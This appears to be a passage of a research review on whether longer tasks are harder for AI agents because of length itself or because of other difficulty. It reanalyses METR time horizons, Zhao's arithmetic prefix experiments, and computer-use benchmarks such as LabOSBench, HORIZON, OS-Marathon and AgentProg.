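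An AI's repeated runs on a task have the same outcome much more often than they would if all tasks of the same length were equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed METR's results for 26 AIs on 228 software tasks. All of an AI's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected from a curve based only on how long tasks take humans.

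Zhao uses this agreement to estimate how the failure rate changes within tasks. In the mixture of easy and hard tasks, two runs of the same one-hour task both succeed 71% of the time if the task is easy and 0.4% if it is hard, or about 36% on average. That is also the agent's success rate on single runs of two-hour tasks. The two rates match because, with a constant failure rate, two runs of a one-hour task are as likely to include a failure as one run of an equally hard two-hour task.

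If the failure rate rises during a task, two successes on a one-hour task are more likely than one success on a two-hour task, because the second hour is riskier than the first. More generally, succeeding twice on a task of length *t* is as likely as succeeding once on a task 2^(1/*k*) times as long. In METR's larger set of tasks, Zhao estimates 1/*k* at 0.46 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was therefore about as likely to succeed twice on a one-hour task as once on an 83-minute task, which suggests a rising failure rate.

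Zhao found similar results for other leading models. The 95% confidence intervals indicated a rising rate for all five models in METR's original data and for nine of the ten in the larger set. But when Zhao used only the tasks in the larger set whose lengths came from timing people, the intervals indicated a rising rate for none of the ten. None of Zhao's main analyses gave clear evidence of a falling rate.

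The method also requires runs to be independent. If several runs fail because of the same server problem, their outcomes will match for a reason unrelated to the task, and the failure rate will seem to rise when it doesn't. Zhao repeated the analysis with pairs of runs from different batches. All five leading models in the original data again showed a rising rate. In the larger set, five models had enough pairs to analyze, and three of them showed a rising rate.

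Even with independent runs, agreement only shows that some tasks are reliably easier for an agent than others. They could be easier because they require less reasoning, because the agent knows the software, or because the controls are large. To apply Zhao's method to a computer-use benchmark, we would also have to assume that long and short tasks have the same mix of these advantages.

### Are the first steps of a long task as hard as a short task?

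Zhao calls this the prefix assumption because it treats a short task as the beginning of a longer one. It requires the first hour of a two-hour task to be as hard, on average, as a one-hour task. The assumption would not hold if the longer tasks in a benchmark used more specialised software, because the agent would face a higher risk of failure from the start.

A violation of this kind can look just like a failure rate that rises during each run. In the example at the start of this section, the total risk of failure grows roughly in proportion to *n*^1.2, where *n* is the number of steps. A risk per step that rises during each run could produce the whole exponent. So could a risk per step that is constant within each run but higher in longer tasks, growing in proportion to *n*^0.2.

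Zhao proves that any final results compatible with the prefix assumption are equally compatible with its being false. As long as success falls with length, we can draw a single declining curve through the success rates and suppose that every run follows it. The final results would fit this supposition even if longer tasks were harder from the start. To test the assumption, we need to know whether runs were still correct at a fixed point before the end.

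Zhao ran four preregistered experiments, although the plans were kept in dated files rather than an outside registry. The models received a starting number and two lists of numbers. At each step, they had to multiply the previous result by the next number in one list and add the next number in the other. Starting from 2, for example, multiplying by 3 and adding 1 gives 7. The first half of each long task had the same starting number, operations and correct answers as the corresponding short task.

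Each experiment used 100 new problems, and the model attempted each problem eight times at each length. The first three experiments tested Qwen3-8B and the fourth tested gpt-oss-20b, both openly available reasoning models. The table shows how much less often the model got all the shared first steps right when the task was twice as long.

| Experiment | Steps in short and long task | Drop on the shared steps | 95% interval |
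|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, first | 24 and 48 | 15.5 points | 10.7 to 20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, second, same settings | 24 and 48 | 14.0 points | 9.8 to 18.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, second, recommended settings | 24 and 48 | 12.8 points | 8.3 to 17.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, third | 24 and 48 | 9.5 points | 5.1 to 14.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 points | 26.0 to 36.7 |

In the first experiment, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when the task ended there, compared with 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. The operations were the same, so harder operations can't explain the difference. The prefix assumption was therefore false on this task.

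For Qwen3-8B, the extra failures came mostly near the end of the shared steps. With the recommended settings in the second experiment, the shorter and longer tasks showed almost no difference over the first six steps. Between steps 19 and 24, 1.8% of previously correct runs went wrong if the task ended at step 24, and 13.4% if it continued to step 48. For gpt-oss-20b, a difference was already clear between steps 25 and 30 of the 48 shared steps.

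Longer tasks also had longer lists, so Zhao tested whether the drop came from the additional input or from having to produce more answers. In some versions, the model received the long lists but was told to output only the first half of the values. The next table shows how much of the total drop came from each change.

| Change | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the instruction to output only the first values | −3.3 points | 3.3 points |
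| Doubling the length of the lists | 11.5 points | 16.9 points |
| Asking for all the values and removing the instruction | 1.3 points | 11.4 points |
| Total drop | 9.5 points | 31.5 points |

For Qwen3-8B, the longer lists account for more than the whole drop, because the extra instruction seems to have helped slightly. The longer lists added only 144 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) to the input, far less than a typical long document. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists account for about half of the drop, and asking for more values also made a clear difference. Some of that could come from the 69 of 800 runs on the longest tasks that gave no readable answer. But even if all 69 had got the shared steps right, the total drop would have been at least 22.8 points.

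Doubling the length of the lists made Qwen3-8B generate 1.42 times as much text, even though it had to output the same number of values. We therefore can't tell from this whether the model had more trouble finding the right entry in a longer list or made more mistakes because its reasoning was longer. In another version, each step was a separate calculation written out in full, so the model did not have to look anything up or use an earlier answer. Doubling the number of calculations still lowered accuracy on the first half by 3.6 points, from 99.9%.

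The failure rate also rose within runs. In the first experiment, the chance that one run got all 48 steps right was 49.5 percentage points lower than the chance that two runs both got the first 24 right. If, on every problem, the second half had been no riskier than the first, the chance of getting all 48 right could not have been the lower of the two. Both explanations for the agent at the start of this section therefore applied: steps became riskier later in a run, and the same steps were riskier in a longer task.

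Zhao also reanalysed the Qwen3-8B experiments like ordinary benchmark results, recording only whether each run got every step right. In all five comparisons, the failure rate seemed to rise more steeply than when Zhao followed the runs step by step. The estimates are too unreliable to show how much more steeply. But if METR's longer tasks are also harder from the start, Zhao's estimates for the leading models exaggerate how quickly the risk of failure rises within each task.

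These experiments used synthetic arithmetic in text, with no screen, mouse or software to operate. The effects might not be as large for a computer-use agent, which may be able to reopen a document or see that it has filled in the wrong field. But the experiments show that doubling the length of a task can make its first half harder, even when the steps in that half stay the same.

Whether to attribute this extra difficulty to length depends partly on what the longer task adds. If we lengthen an expense claim by adding receipts, the inbox naturally gets fuller, and the agent has more to remember. But we could also fill the inbox with irrelevant messages without giving the agent more work. Zhao's long lists had the same effect when the model had to use only their first half.

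### How difficulty rises with human time

METR's method assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AIs by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight line with a flexible curve, *f*, that converts human time into difficulty:

log-odds of success = ability of the AI − β · *f*(log₂ *t*)

They used the same curve for all 26 AIs, and here β is a single slope that those AIs share.

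The curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. An AI whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold. With METR's typical slope, an AI that completes 90% of 2-minute tasks should complete about 46% of 30-minute tasks, but with the nearly flat curve its success rate would fall only a little.

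Nguyen and Fithian tested the flexible curve on groups of related tasks left out of the fit. It predicted success better than a straight line on all 12 of their measures, although not every difference was statistically clear. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, many of them from around the time of GPT-4. For the strongest AIs, the curve and the straight line predicted nearly the same success rates.

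Overhead, such as reading instructions, could explain the flat part, because it adds time to a task without adding work. Some of the slope at the short end could come from a change in the type of task. Kwa and colleagues note a jump in success rates between tasks that take less than a minute and longer ones. The two groups come from different collections, and the shortest tasks require only a single step, such as choosing which of four files is a shell script.

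In a second version of the model, Nguyen and Fithian estimate a separate difficulty for each task from the results of all the AIs. They also allow related tasks to be harder or easier as a group, much as the InteractiveWorld analysis gave each family its own starting level. These estimates can show how well human time predicts failure, but they don't separate length from difficulty, because a task's estimated difficulty reflects everything that makes AIs fail, including its number of steps. They therefore can't show whether a long task would become easier if it had fewer steps of the same kind.

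The median task in the original OSWorld took people just under 2 minutes, and many took between 2 and 15. If computer-use tasks followed the same curve, success rates would hardly fall as human time increased across much of that benchmark. We don't know whether they do, because the curve comes from software tasks. OSWorld 2.0 would be less affected, since only about 9 of its 108 tasks take less than half an hour.

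### How much tasks of the same length differ

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) kept the straight line but allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task that takes people 4.7 times as long. A 10-minute task that hard could therefore be as difficult for an AI as a typical 47-minute one. At two standard deviations, the factor is more than 20.

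These differences make it important to say which tasks a time horizon refers to. In Moss's model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty that takes people about 21 minutes. Its average success rate across all tasks of a given length reaches 80% only when the tasks take about 0.8 minutes, because some are so hard that they pull the average down. METR's 80% horizon for the model was 15 minutes.

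In comments on Moss's article, METR researchers agreed that the figure for randomly picked tasks is the more useful one, but they doubted it was so short. One of them had built a similar model and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AIs. They and Moss probably disagree because Moss counted errors in human times as differences in difficulty. If a task recorded as taking an hour really takes three, it will look unusually hard for its length.

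METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of 4. Comparing the variances suggests that these errors could account for roughly a quarter of Moss's spread for tasks where one person was timed, and nearly half for tasks where the length was estimated. Most of the variation would still come from real differences between tasks.

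Computer-use benchmarks could have even more variation, because familiarity and grounding also differ between their tasks, and OSWorld 2.0's human times are rough estimates.

### What a computer-use benchmark would need to publish

To fit any of these models, researchers need the result of each run on each task, along with the task's human time or reference action count. An overall score isn't enough, which is why METR had to assume a slope for OSWorld. METR publishes the raw data and analysis code for its own time horizons, so Hamilton, Zhao and others could reanalyse them. Researchers also need to know which results came from the same agent with the same tools and step limit. Without that information, any failures caused by the limit would be counted as evidence that the tasks were hard.

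Benchmark developers should report each person's time and whether anyone completed the task or a researcher estimated its length. Without this information, tasks that are difficult for agents are hard to distinguish from tasks with inaccurate times. With reference action counts, researchers could also test whether human time still predicts failure among tasks with the same number of actions. Labels for the application and type of task would allow comparisons of short and long tasks within each group, but only if each group contained both.

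Each agent would have to attempt each task at least twice, and preferably about eight times, as in METR's evaluations. The benchmark should record when each run started so that researchers can compare runs from different batches. It would also need to reset the software completely between runs. Otherwise, a file or booking left behind by one run could change the starting state of the next, and the two would not be independent.

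Results from many different agents would help estimate the difficulty of each task, as long as mostly the same tasks are hard for all of them. In computer use, different tasks are sometimes hard for different agents. For example, two agents each did better in a different calendar application, so a single difficulty score per task would be wrong for at least one of them.

None of this would test the prefix assumption, because that takes results from partway through each run. OSWorld 2.0's checkpoints don't provide such results, because scripts grade them only after the run ends. A missing attachment could mean that the agent never created the file or deleted it 200 steps later. Evaluators could find out which happened by saving the computer's state whenever an agent finishes a stage of the task and grading each saved state.

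Those intermediate results would be useful only if short and long tasks began the same way. For example, a benchmark could include an expense claim with five receipts and another with the same five followed by five more, then check the first five entries in both to see whether the longer claim made them harder. Each agent might not have to attempt both versions of every claim. When Zhao randomly assigned half of an experiment's 100 problems to each length, the difference was still statistically significant in all 200 random divisions for the second experiment and in 76% of them for the third.

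## Which experiments change length and hold the rest fixed?

Researchers can lengthen a task by joining several short tasks, inserting extra steps, or repeating the same work on more items. The software usually stays the same, so a drop in success is less likely to be due to unfamiliar applications than in an ordinary comparison of short and long tasks. But the steps may still get harder, and checking this requires measuring how often the agent completes each part as a separate task.

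### Comparing a task with its parts

Suppose a task consists of three subtasks, which an agent completes 90%, 80% and 70% of the time when it attempts each one separately. If combining them doesn't change how reliably the agent completes each one, it should complete the whole task about 50% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7). If it succeeds only 35% of the time, the difficulty of the separate subtasks doesn't explain the other 15 percentage points. Perhaps the agent had more to remember, or an early mistake spoiled a later subtask.

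The product already includes the most basic effect of length, which is that three subtasks give an agent more chances to fail than one. A result of exactly 50% would therefore show only that the agent was as reliable in the long task as in the short ones, not that length is harmless.

This test assumes that the whole task requires the three subtasks and nothing else. If the agent also has to work out their order, that extra work could cause a shortfall. Each subtask tested alone must start from the state a long run would have reached if the earlier subtasks had succeeded, and the agent needs the same tools and enough steps in both cases. The agent also must not be able to repair a failed subtask later. If it notices and corrects a wrong entry during the third subtask, its success rate on the whole task can exceed the product.

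We also have to calculate the product separately for each task. Suppose every task in a benchmark has three subtasks, and an agent always completes the subtasks in half of the tasks but completes those in the other half only 60% of the time. Its average success rate on subtasks is 80%, which would predict success on 51% of the tasks. It will actually complete about 61%, so anyone who used the average would wrongly conclude that joining subtasks helps.

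### Eight simulated instruments

In *LabOSBench*, Zou, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested agents on both whole workflows and their parts. They built browser simulations of eight scientific instruments, such as electron microscopes, and divided the procedure for each into 8 to 20 subtasks. To test a single subtask, they started the simulator in the state it would be in if all the earlier subtasks had been done correctly. In the whole workflows, the agent had to do every subtask itself, starting from the first.

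GPT-5.5 attempted each subtask twice and each whole workflow ten times. The product column multiplies its success rates on the individual subtasks.

| Instrument | Subtasks | Average subtask success | Product | Whole workflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-dispersive spectroscopy | 8 | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Atom probe tomography | 12 | 92% | 25% | 80% |
| X-ray diffraction | 8 | 63% | 0% | 60% |
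| Scanning electron microscope | 12 | 83% | 0% | 0% |
| Scanning probe microscope | 14 | 79% | 0% | 0% |
| Focused ion beam | 20 | 65% | 0% | 0% |
| Transmission electron microscope | 10 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Light microscope | 12 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12 | 73% | 16% | 26% |

Zou and colleagues infer "severe error accumulation" from the gap between the 26% for whole workflows and the much higher subtask average. But an agent that completed each of 12 subtasks 73% of the time would complete all 12 only about 2% of the time, even if mistakes never made later subtasks harder. GPT-5.5 did better on whole workflows than the product of its subtask success rates predicts.

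We can learn little about the effect of joining subtasks from the five workflows that GPT-5.5 never completed. Each contains between two and seven subtasks that GPT-5.5 failed both times when it attempted them separately, and one impossible subtask is enough to make a workflow impossible. Four of the five include a subtask that none of the 12 systems tested ever completed, such as tilting the ion-beam instrument's stage to about 10 degrees. People also scored below 100% on the subtasks for these five instruments, but scored 100% on those for the other three.

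Only the spectroscopy workflow shows a shortfall. GPT-5.5 passed all 16 subtask runs but only seven of ten runs of the whole workflow. Running every subtask twice is equivalent to running the workflow twice, so an agent whose true pass rate on the workflow was 70% would pass all 16 subtask runs about 49% of the time. The shortfall could easily be due to chance, and so could the opposite result for atom probe tomography, where the product of the subtask pass rates is low only because GPT-5.5 failed two subtasks once each.

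Chance is unlikely to explain the X-ray diffraction results. GPT-5.5 failed both attempts at each of three subtasks (selecting a specimen, setting the angles and running the scan), yet it completed six of ten whole workflows, which require all three. Even if its true success rate on the workflow were only 30%, an agent that was as reliable on the separate subtasks as within the workflow would fail all six subtask runs at most about 0.1% of the time.

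The two settings must therefore differ in some way that affects success. The wording of the instructions or the way the software detects a completed subtask might matter. An unusual starting state probably doesn't explain why GPT-5.5 couldn't select a specimen, because that is the first subtask and should start from the same screen in both settings. Until someone explains the difference, we can't assume that the subtask rates apply within the workflow.

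Two runs per subtask are also far too few for this test. If an agent has a 95% chance of completing each of 12 subtasks, the product of those chances is 54%. Even with 20 runs of each subtask, or 240 in total, the 95% confidence interval for the product would be roughly 38% to 76%.

Starting from a correct state removes several difficulties at once. Earlier mistakes can't have left the screen in the wrong state, and the agent has no long history to search. It also doesn't have to remember which stages it has finished or decide what comes next. A shortfall would measure the combined effect of these difficulties without showing which mattered. Evaluators could learn more by starting from the correct state but giving the agent the record of a successful run up to that point, which would restore the long history without the earlier mistakes.

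A fresh start can also make a subtask harder, because the agent hasn't already seen where the controls are, as it would have if it had just set the scan angles in the previous subtask.

### Adding steps to tasks an agent can do

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks that an agent had completed. Their benchmark, HORIZON, measures a task's length by the fewest actions a perfect agent would need. Finding and buying wireless headphones for less than $200, for example, takes eight. The benchmark covers websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. The operating-system tasks use typed commands, and agents on the websites select numbered page elements, so neither tests whether an agent can click accurately on a control.

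Wang and colleagues extend tasks in two ways. Depth extension inserts necessary steps between existing ones. In the operating-system tasks, each extension typically adds one or two permission checks. Breadth extension joins independent tasks, such as finding the total of a cancelled order and adding a product to a wish list. They give the minimum length of a joined task as the sum of the minimum lengths of its parts plus an allowance for coordination, such as switching between goals and checking that earlier work is intact.

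Across all levels of extension, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 24.1% of 767 web runs and 40.3% of 2,146 operating-system runs. Success on web tasks fell sharply after very few extensions, while operating-system tasks could be extended further before success dropped. The overall percentages depend on the number of runs at each level, so they don't show which kind of task is harder at the same length.

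Wang and colleagues say that length, together with the dependencies it creates, is the main difference between levels. The longer web tasks use the same sites and build on the same original requests, which rules out some other differences. But the inserted steps differ from the existing ones. For example, checking a file's permissions before changing it requires a decision that the original task may not have needed. If agents often get such checks wrong, depth extension raises the average difficulty of a step as well as the number of steps.

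The coordination that joined tasks require is more clearly an effect of length. In one run, the agent added a laundry detergent to a wish list and found that the latest cancelled order came to $365.42. It then decided it still needed to add a detergent. It could not have made this mistake if it had received only one of the requests.

Joining tasks can also change the instructions and the pages. *Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web* (2023) compared four agents on joined web tasks and found that success tended to fall as instructions got longer and page elements were more deeply nested. Longer instructions are hard to avoid when a task contains more requests, but an evaluator could keep nesting fixed because it is a property of the page.

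HORIZON defines depth in two ways, which makes its results harder to interpret. The main text defines depth as the number of decision points along a route, so a purely sequential task has a depth of 1. The charts of success rates use the number of subtasks instead. Five unconditional errands would have a depth of 1 under the first definition and 5 under the second. The website for *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* reports each model's "break level", the first depth at which success drops sharply. A drop at that level could mean that the model struggles with more work or with more decisions.

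It is also unclear which tasks each level includes. Wang and colleagues say that each level contains all the tasks from the level below plus some longer ones, but they also say that each point on the charts covers only tasks of the same depth. Suppose each level adds the same number of tasks, and an agent completes all the tasks added at the first three levels but none of those added at the fourth. Its success rate at the fourth level would be 75% under the first description and 0% under the second.

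Wang and colleagues selected web and operating-system tasks that GPT-5-mini completed in a baseline run, but completing a task once doesn't mean completing it every time. If we assumed that each task had a success rate of 100%, the product would be 100% too, and we would count every failure on a joined task as part of the shortfall. Suppose instead that half of the available tasks have a success rate of 95% and half have a rate of 50%. The tasks that the agent completes in one run will have an average success rate of about 79%, and the agent will complete three of them in a row only about half the time. Success would seem to fall from 100% to 50% even if joining the tasks had no effect.

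Wang and colleagues give exact success rates by level only for the simulated robot, which is not a computer-use task. GPT-5-mini succeeded 92.6% of the time at the shortest length, then 40.7%, 25.9% and 7.4% as tasks got longer. Compounding alone would explain the drop from 92.6% to 40.7% only if the longer task consisted of about 12 parts, each as hard as the original. One recorded failure suggests that longer tasks also added new requirements. The robot picked up a cube and then tried to pick up a second with the same gripper, without putting down the first. A task that ends when the robot lifts one cube doesn't test whether the agent will remember to release it. The agent also had to write its whole plan in advance, so it couldn't correct the mistake after seeing the result.

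Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer. But this change isn't shown directly in their figures, which divide failures by task type and model, not by length.

### Repeating the same work

Lengthening a task by repetition avoids one problem with HORIZON's extensions, because the added steps are of a kind the task already contains. In OS-Marathon, Wu and colleagues test agents on 100 tasks, such as entering a stack of receipts into an expense report or grading a class's exams. Each task begins with preparation, repeats a similar subtask for every item, and ends with closing steps such as sending the finished form. The tasks take people roughly 50 to 200 steps.

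The best agent, GPT-5.4 with its built-in computer-use tools, completed 11.53% of the tasks, compared with 82.62% for people. No other agent completed more than 3%. The human figure is puzzling because it is higher than the 80.52% of subtasks that people completed, even though completing a task should require getting every subtask right. This could happen if the tasks they failed had unusually many subtasks, or if the two scores use different criteria.

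GPT-5.4 completed 51.39% of the subtasks, but we can't use this rate in the product test. Wu and colleagues measured it during whole tasks, so it already includes items the agent never reached and damage from earlier mistakes. Comparing shorter and longer tasks is more informative.

| GPT-5.4's success on | Tasks that take people up to 100 steps | Tasks that take people 100–200 steps |
|---|---|---|
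| Individual fields | 70.1% | 66.5% |
| Subtasks | 54.9% | 47.9% |
| Whole tasks | 16.2% | 6.8% |

Success on whole tasks fell by more than half, while accuracy on individual fields hardly changed. We would expect roughly this pattern if longer tasks mainly gave the agent more chances to make a mistake. If the longer tasks were twice as long as the shorter ones and each step remained equally reliable, success would fall further, from 16.2% to 2.6%. But the overall score implies that each group contains about 50 tasks, so the agent completed about eight of the shorter ones and three or four of the longer ones. The difference could be due to chance, and the two groups may also contain different kinds of work.

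The repeated items in a task can vary in difficulty. The receipts in OS-Marathon, for example, include scans and photographs taken at different angles and in different lighting. As long as short and long tasks draw on the same mix of items, the average difficulty of an item stays the same. The final steps of a task are harder to control. An expense report may end with totals for each category, which the agent can calculate correctly only if all the earlier amounts are right.

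An agent can also fail by stopping too soon. In one insurance task, GPT-5.4 entered only two of the five supporting documents, then moved on to emailing the form but never sent it. Wu and colleagues suggest that a message such as "Invoice submitted successfully" can lead an agent to treat the whole task as finished, which would be correct if the task had only one invoice.

Wu and colleagues also changed how an agent handled the same tasks. One experiment used a new agent for each item, so no agent had to manage a long run. Another gave a single agent access to a human demonstration of a few items. All the agents used GPT-5.

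| Setup | Subtasks completed |
|---|---|
| One agent for the whole task | 25.3% |
| A new agent for each item | 16.0% |
| One agent with a demonstration | 41.2% |
| A new agent for each item, with a demonstration | 27.4% |

Using a new agent for each item didn't help, which suggests that long histories weren't the main problem. Each new agent inherited earlier agents' mistakes without knowing about them. In one run, the fifth agent deleted receipts that had been uploaded correctly, looked for the originals in the wrong folder and gave up. The sixth found a form that was already filled in, so it uploaded its own receipt and reported success. Each agent had a shorter task but, unlike in LabOSBench, wasn't guaranteed a correct starting state.

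The demonstration raised success by 16 percentage points without changing the number of items, so much of the original difficulty probably came from not knowing the procedure. An agent that enters receipts the wrong way will get the first one wrong as well as the twentieth.

*AgentProg* (Tian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) adds 19 longer tasks to AndroidWorld, the phone benchmark that AnyAppBench also builds on. Some combine different subtasks, and others repeat one operation, such as adding calendar events. In the repetitive tasks, the number of items rises from the usual 3 to 10 or 20. The paper's agent, also called AgentProg, writes its plan as a program with loops and variables, then follows it.

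| Agent | AndroidWorld | Extended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AgentProg | 78.0% | 68.4% |
| Mobile-Agent-v3 (32B) | 73.3% | 28.9% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 64.2% | 36.8% |
| M3A with numbered controls | 39.7% | 28.9% |
| M3A with an accessibility tree | 31.0% | 23.7% |

Tian and colleagues describe the other agents' performance on long tasks as "catastrophic degradation". Errors compounding across items could produce a drop as large as Mobile-Agent-v3's. If that agent completed 73.3% of three-item tasks and were equally reliable on every item, it would complete about 36% of ten-item tasks and 13% of twenty-item tasks. The same calculation for M3A with an accessibility tree gives 2% and less than 0.1%, far below its actual 23.7%.

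These predictions are only rough because AndroidWorld's 116 tasks aren't shorter versions of the 19 extended ones. M3A may do well on the types of task Tian and colleagues chose to extend, or it may complete some types reliably and fail others at any length. Each extended task also accounts for about five percentage points of the success rate on that set. A direct test would report each agent's success on the same operation with 3, 10 and 20 items.

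In another experiment, Tian and colleagues kept the tasks fixed and changed what the agent sees. AgentProg normally hides the details of completed repetitions, so an agent adding its tenth event doesn't have to reread what it did for the first nine. When they removed this feature, success fell from 68.4% to 39.5% on the extended tasks and from 78.0% to 61.6% on the original ones. The larger drop on the extended tasks suggests that irrelevant history becomes more harmful as a run gets longer, although the difference between the two drops amounts to only two or three of the 19 extended tasks.

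*OSWORLD 2.0* excludes repetition and joined subtasks in favour of interdependent steps. Realism is a separate requirement, and not the reason for this exclusion. Wu and colleagues argue that processing receipts or exams one after another is a common part of real work, and that it suits agents well because the repeated steps follow a logic that an agent can learn.

Someone deciding whether to trust an agent with a complicated project would learn more from the benchmark with interdependent tasks, because processing twenty receipts correctly is little evidence that the agent can reconcile conflicting information. The repetitive benchmark is better for measuring the effect of length, because a researcher can add receipts without adding a new kind of problem. Steps in a repetitive task can still vary in how much they depend on each other, since receipts might go into separate reports or all count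 towards one spending limit.

Comparisons of repetitive tasks should use the number of items or actions as well as human time. Shen and colleagues note that people may be slow at repetitive data entry, so a long list can take them a long time even if no entry is difficult.

### Keeping length the same and changing the difficulty

The opposite experiment makes tasks harder without adding steps. If success then falls as much as it does from a benchmark's short tasks to its long ones, difficulty alone is enough to explain the benchmark's decline. Park and colleagues came close to this experiment with indirect instructions, which lowered success without lengthening the shortest solution.

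WorkArena++, a 2024 benchmark of business-software tasks, uses a similar design for longer workflows. It gives agents the same workflows with either explicit instructions or implicit ones that require them to look up the procedure. GPT-4o was too weak for the comparison to show much, but it would be much more informative if a current agent completed, say, 80% of the explicit versions and 50% of the implicit ones.

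Even then, the two versions wouldn't be exactly the same length, because looking up a procedure takes extra actions. To correct for this, evaluators could have the agent open an equally long document in both versions. The document would contain the exact steps for the task in the explicit version and a general policy the agent had to apply in the implicit one.

*Learn from Move* (2026) varies how much evidence an agent needs to work out an interface's rules, and treats this as separate from task length. Its benchmark, LatentGUIWorld, uses short, matched tasks in which agents have to discover how the controls work by trying them. The rules can change between episodes, so an agent can't rely on what it already knows about an application. AnyAppBench keeps the goal the same and changes the application, but the number of actions may change too.

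Outside computer use, Sinha and colleagues gave language models both the plan and the knowledge they needed, then studied how well they executed long tasks. If success still falls as such a task gets longer, a wrong plan or a missing fact can't be the cause. Zhao's arithmetic experiments give models the same kind of help and also keep the first half of each long task identical to the short one.

The closest parallel in computer use is the documentation that Liu and colleagues gave their agents, which supplies much of the plan. They still attribute the failures on longer tasks to weak long-term planning and difficulty retaining context. Their short and long tasks also involve different commands, so the longer tasks may include harder commands. To rule this out, they could test each instruction separately, starting from the correct state, then multiply the success rates and compare the product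 with the agent's success rate on the whole task.
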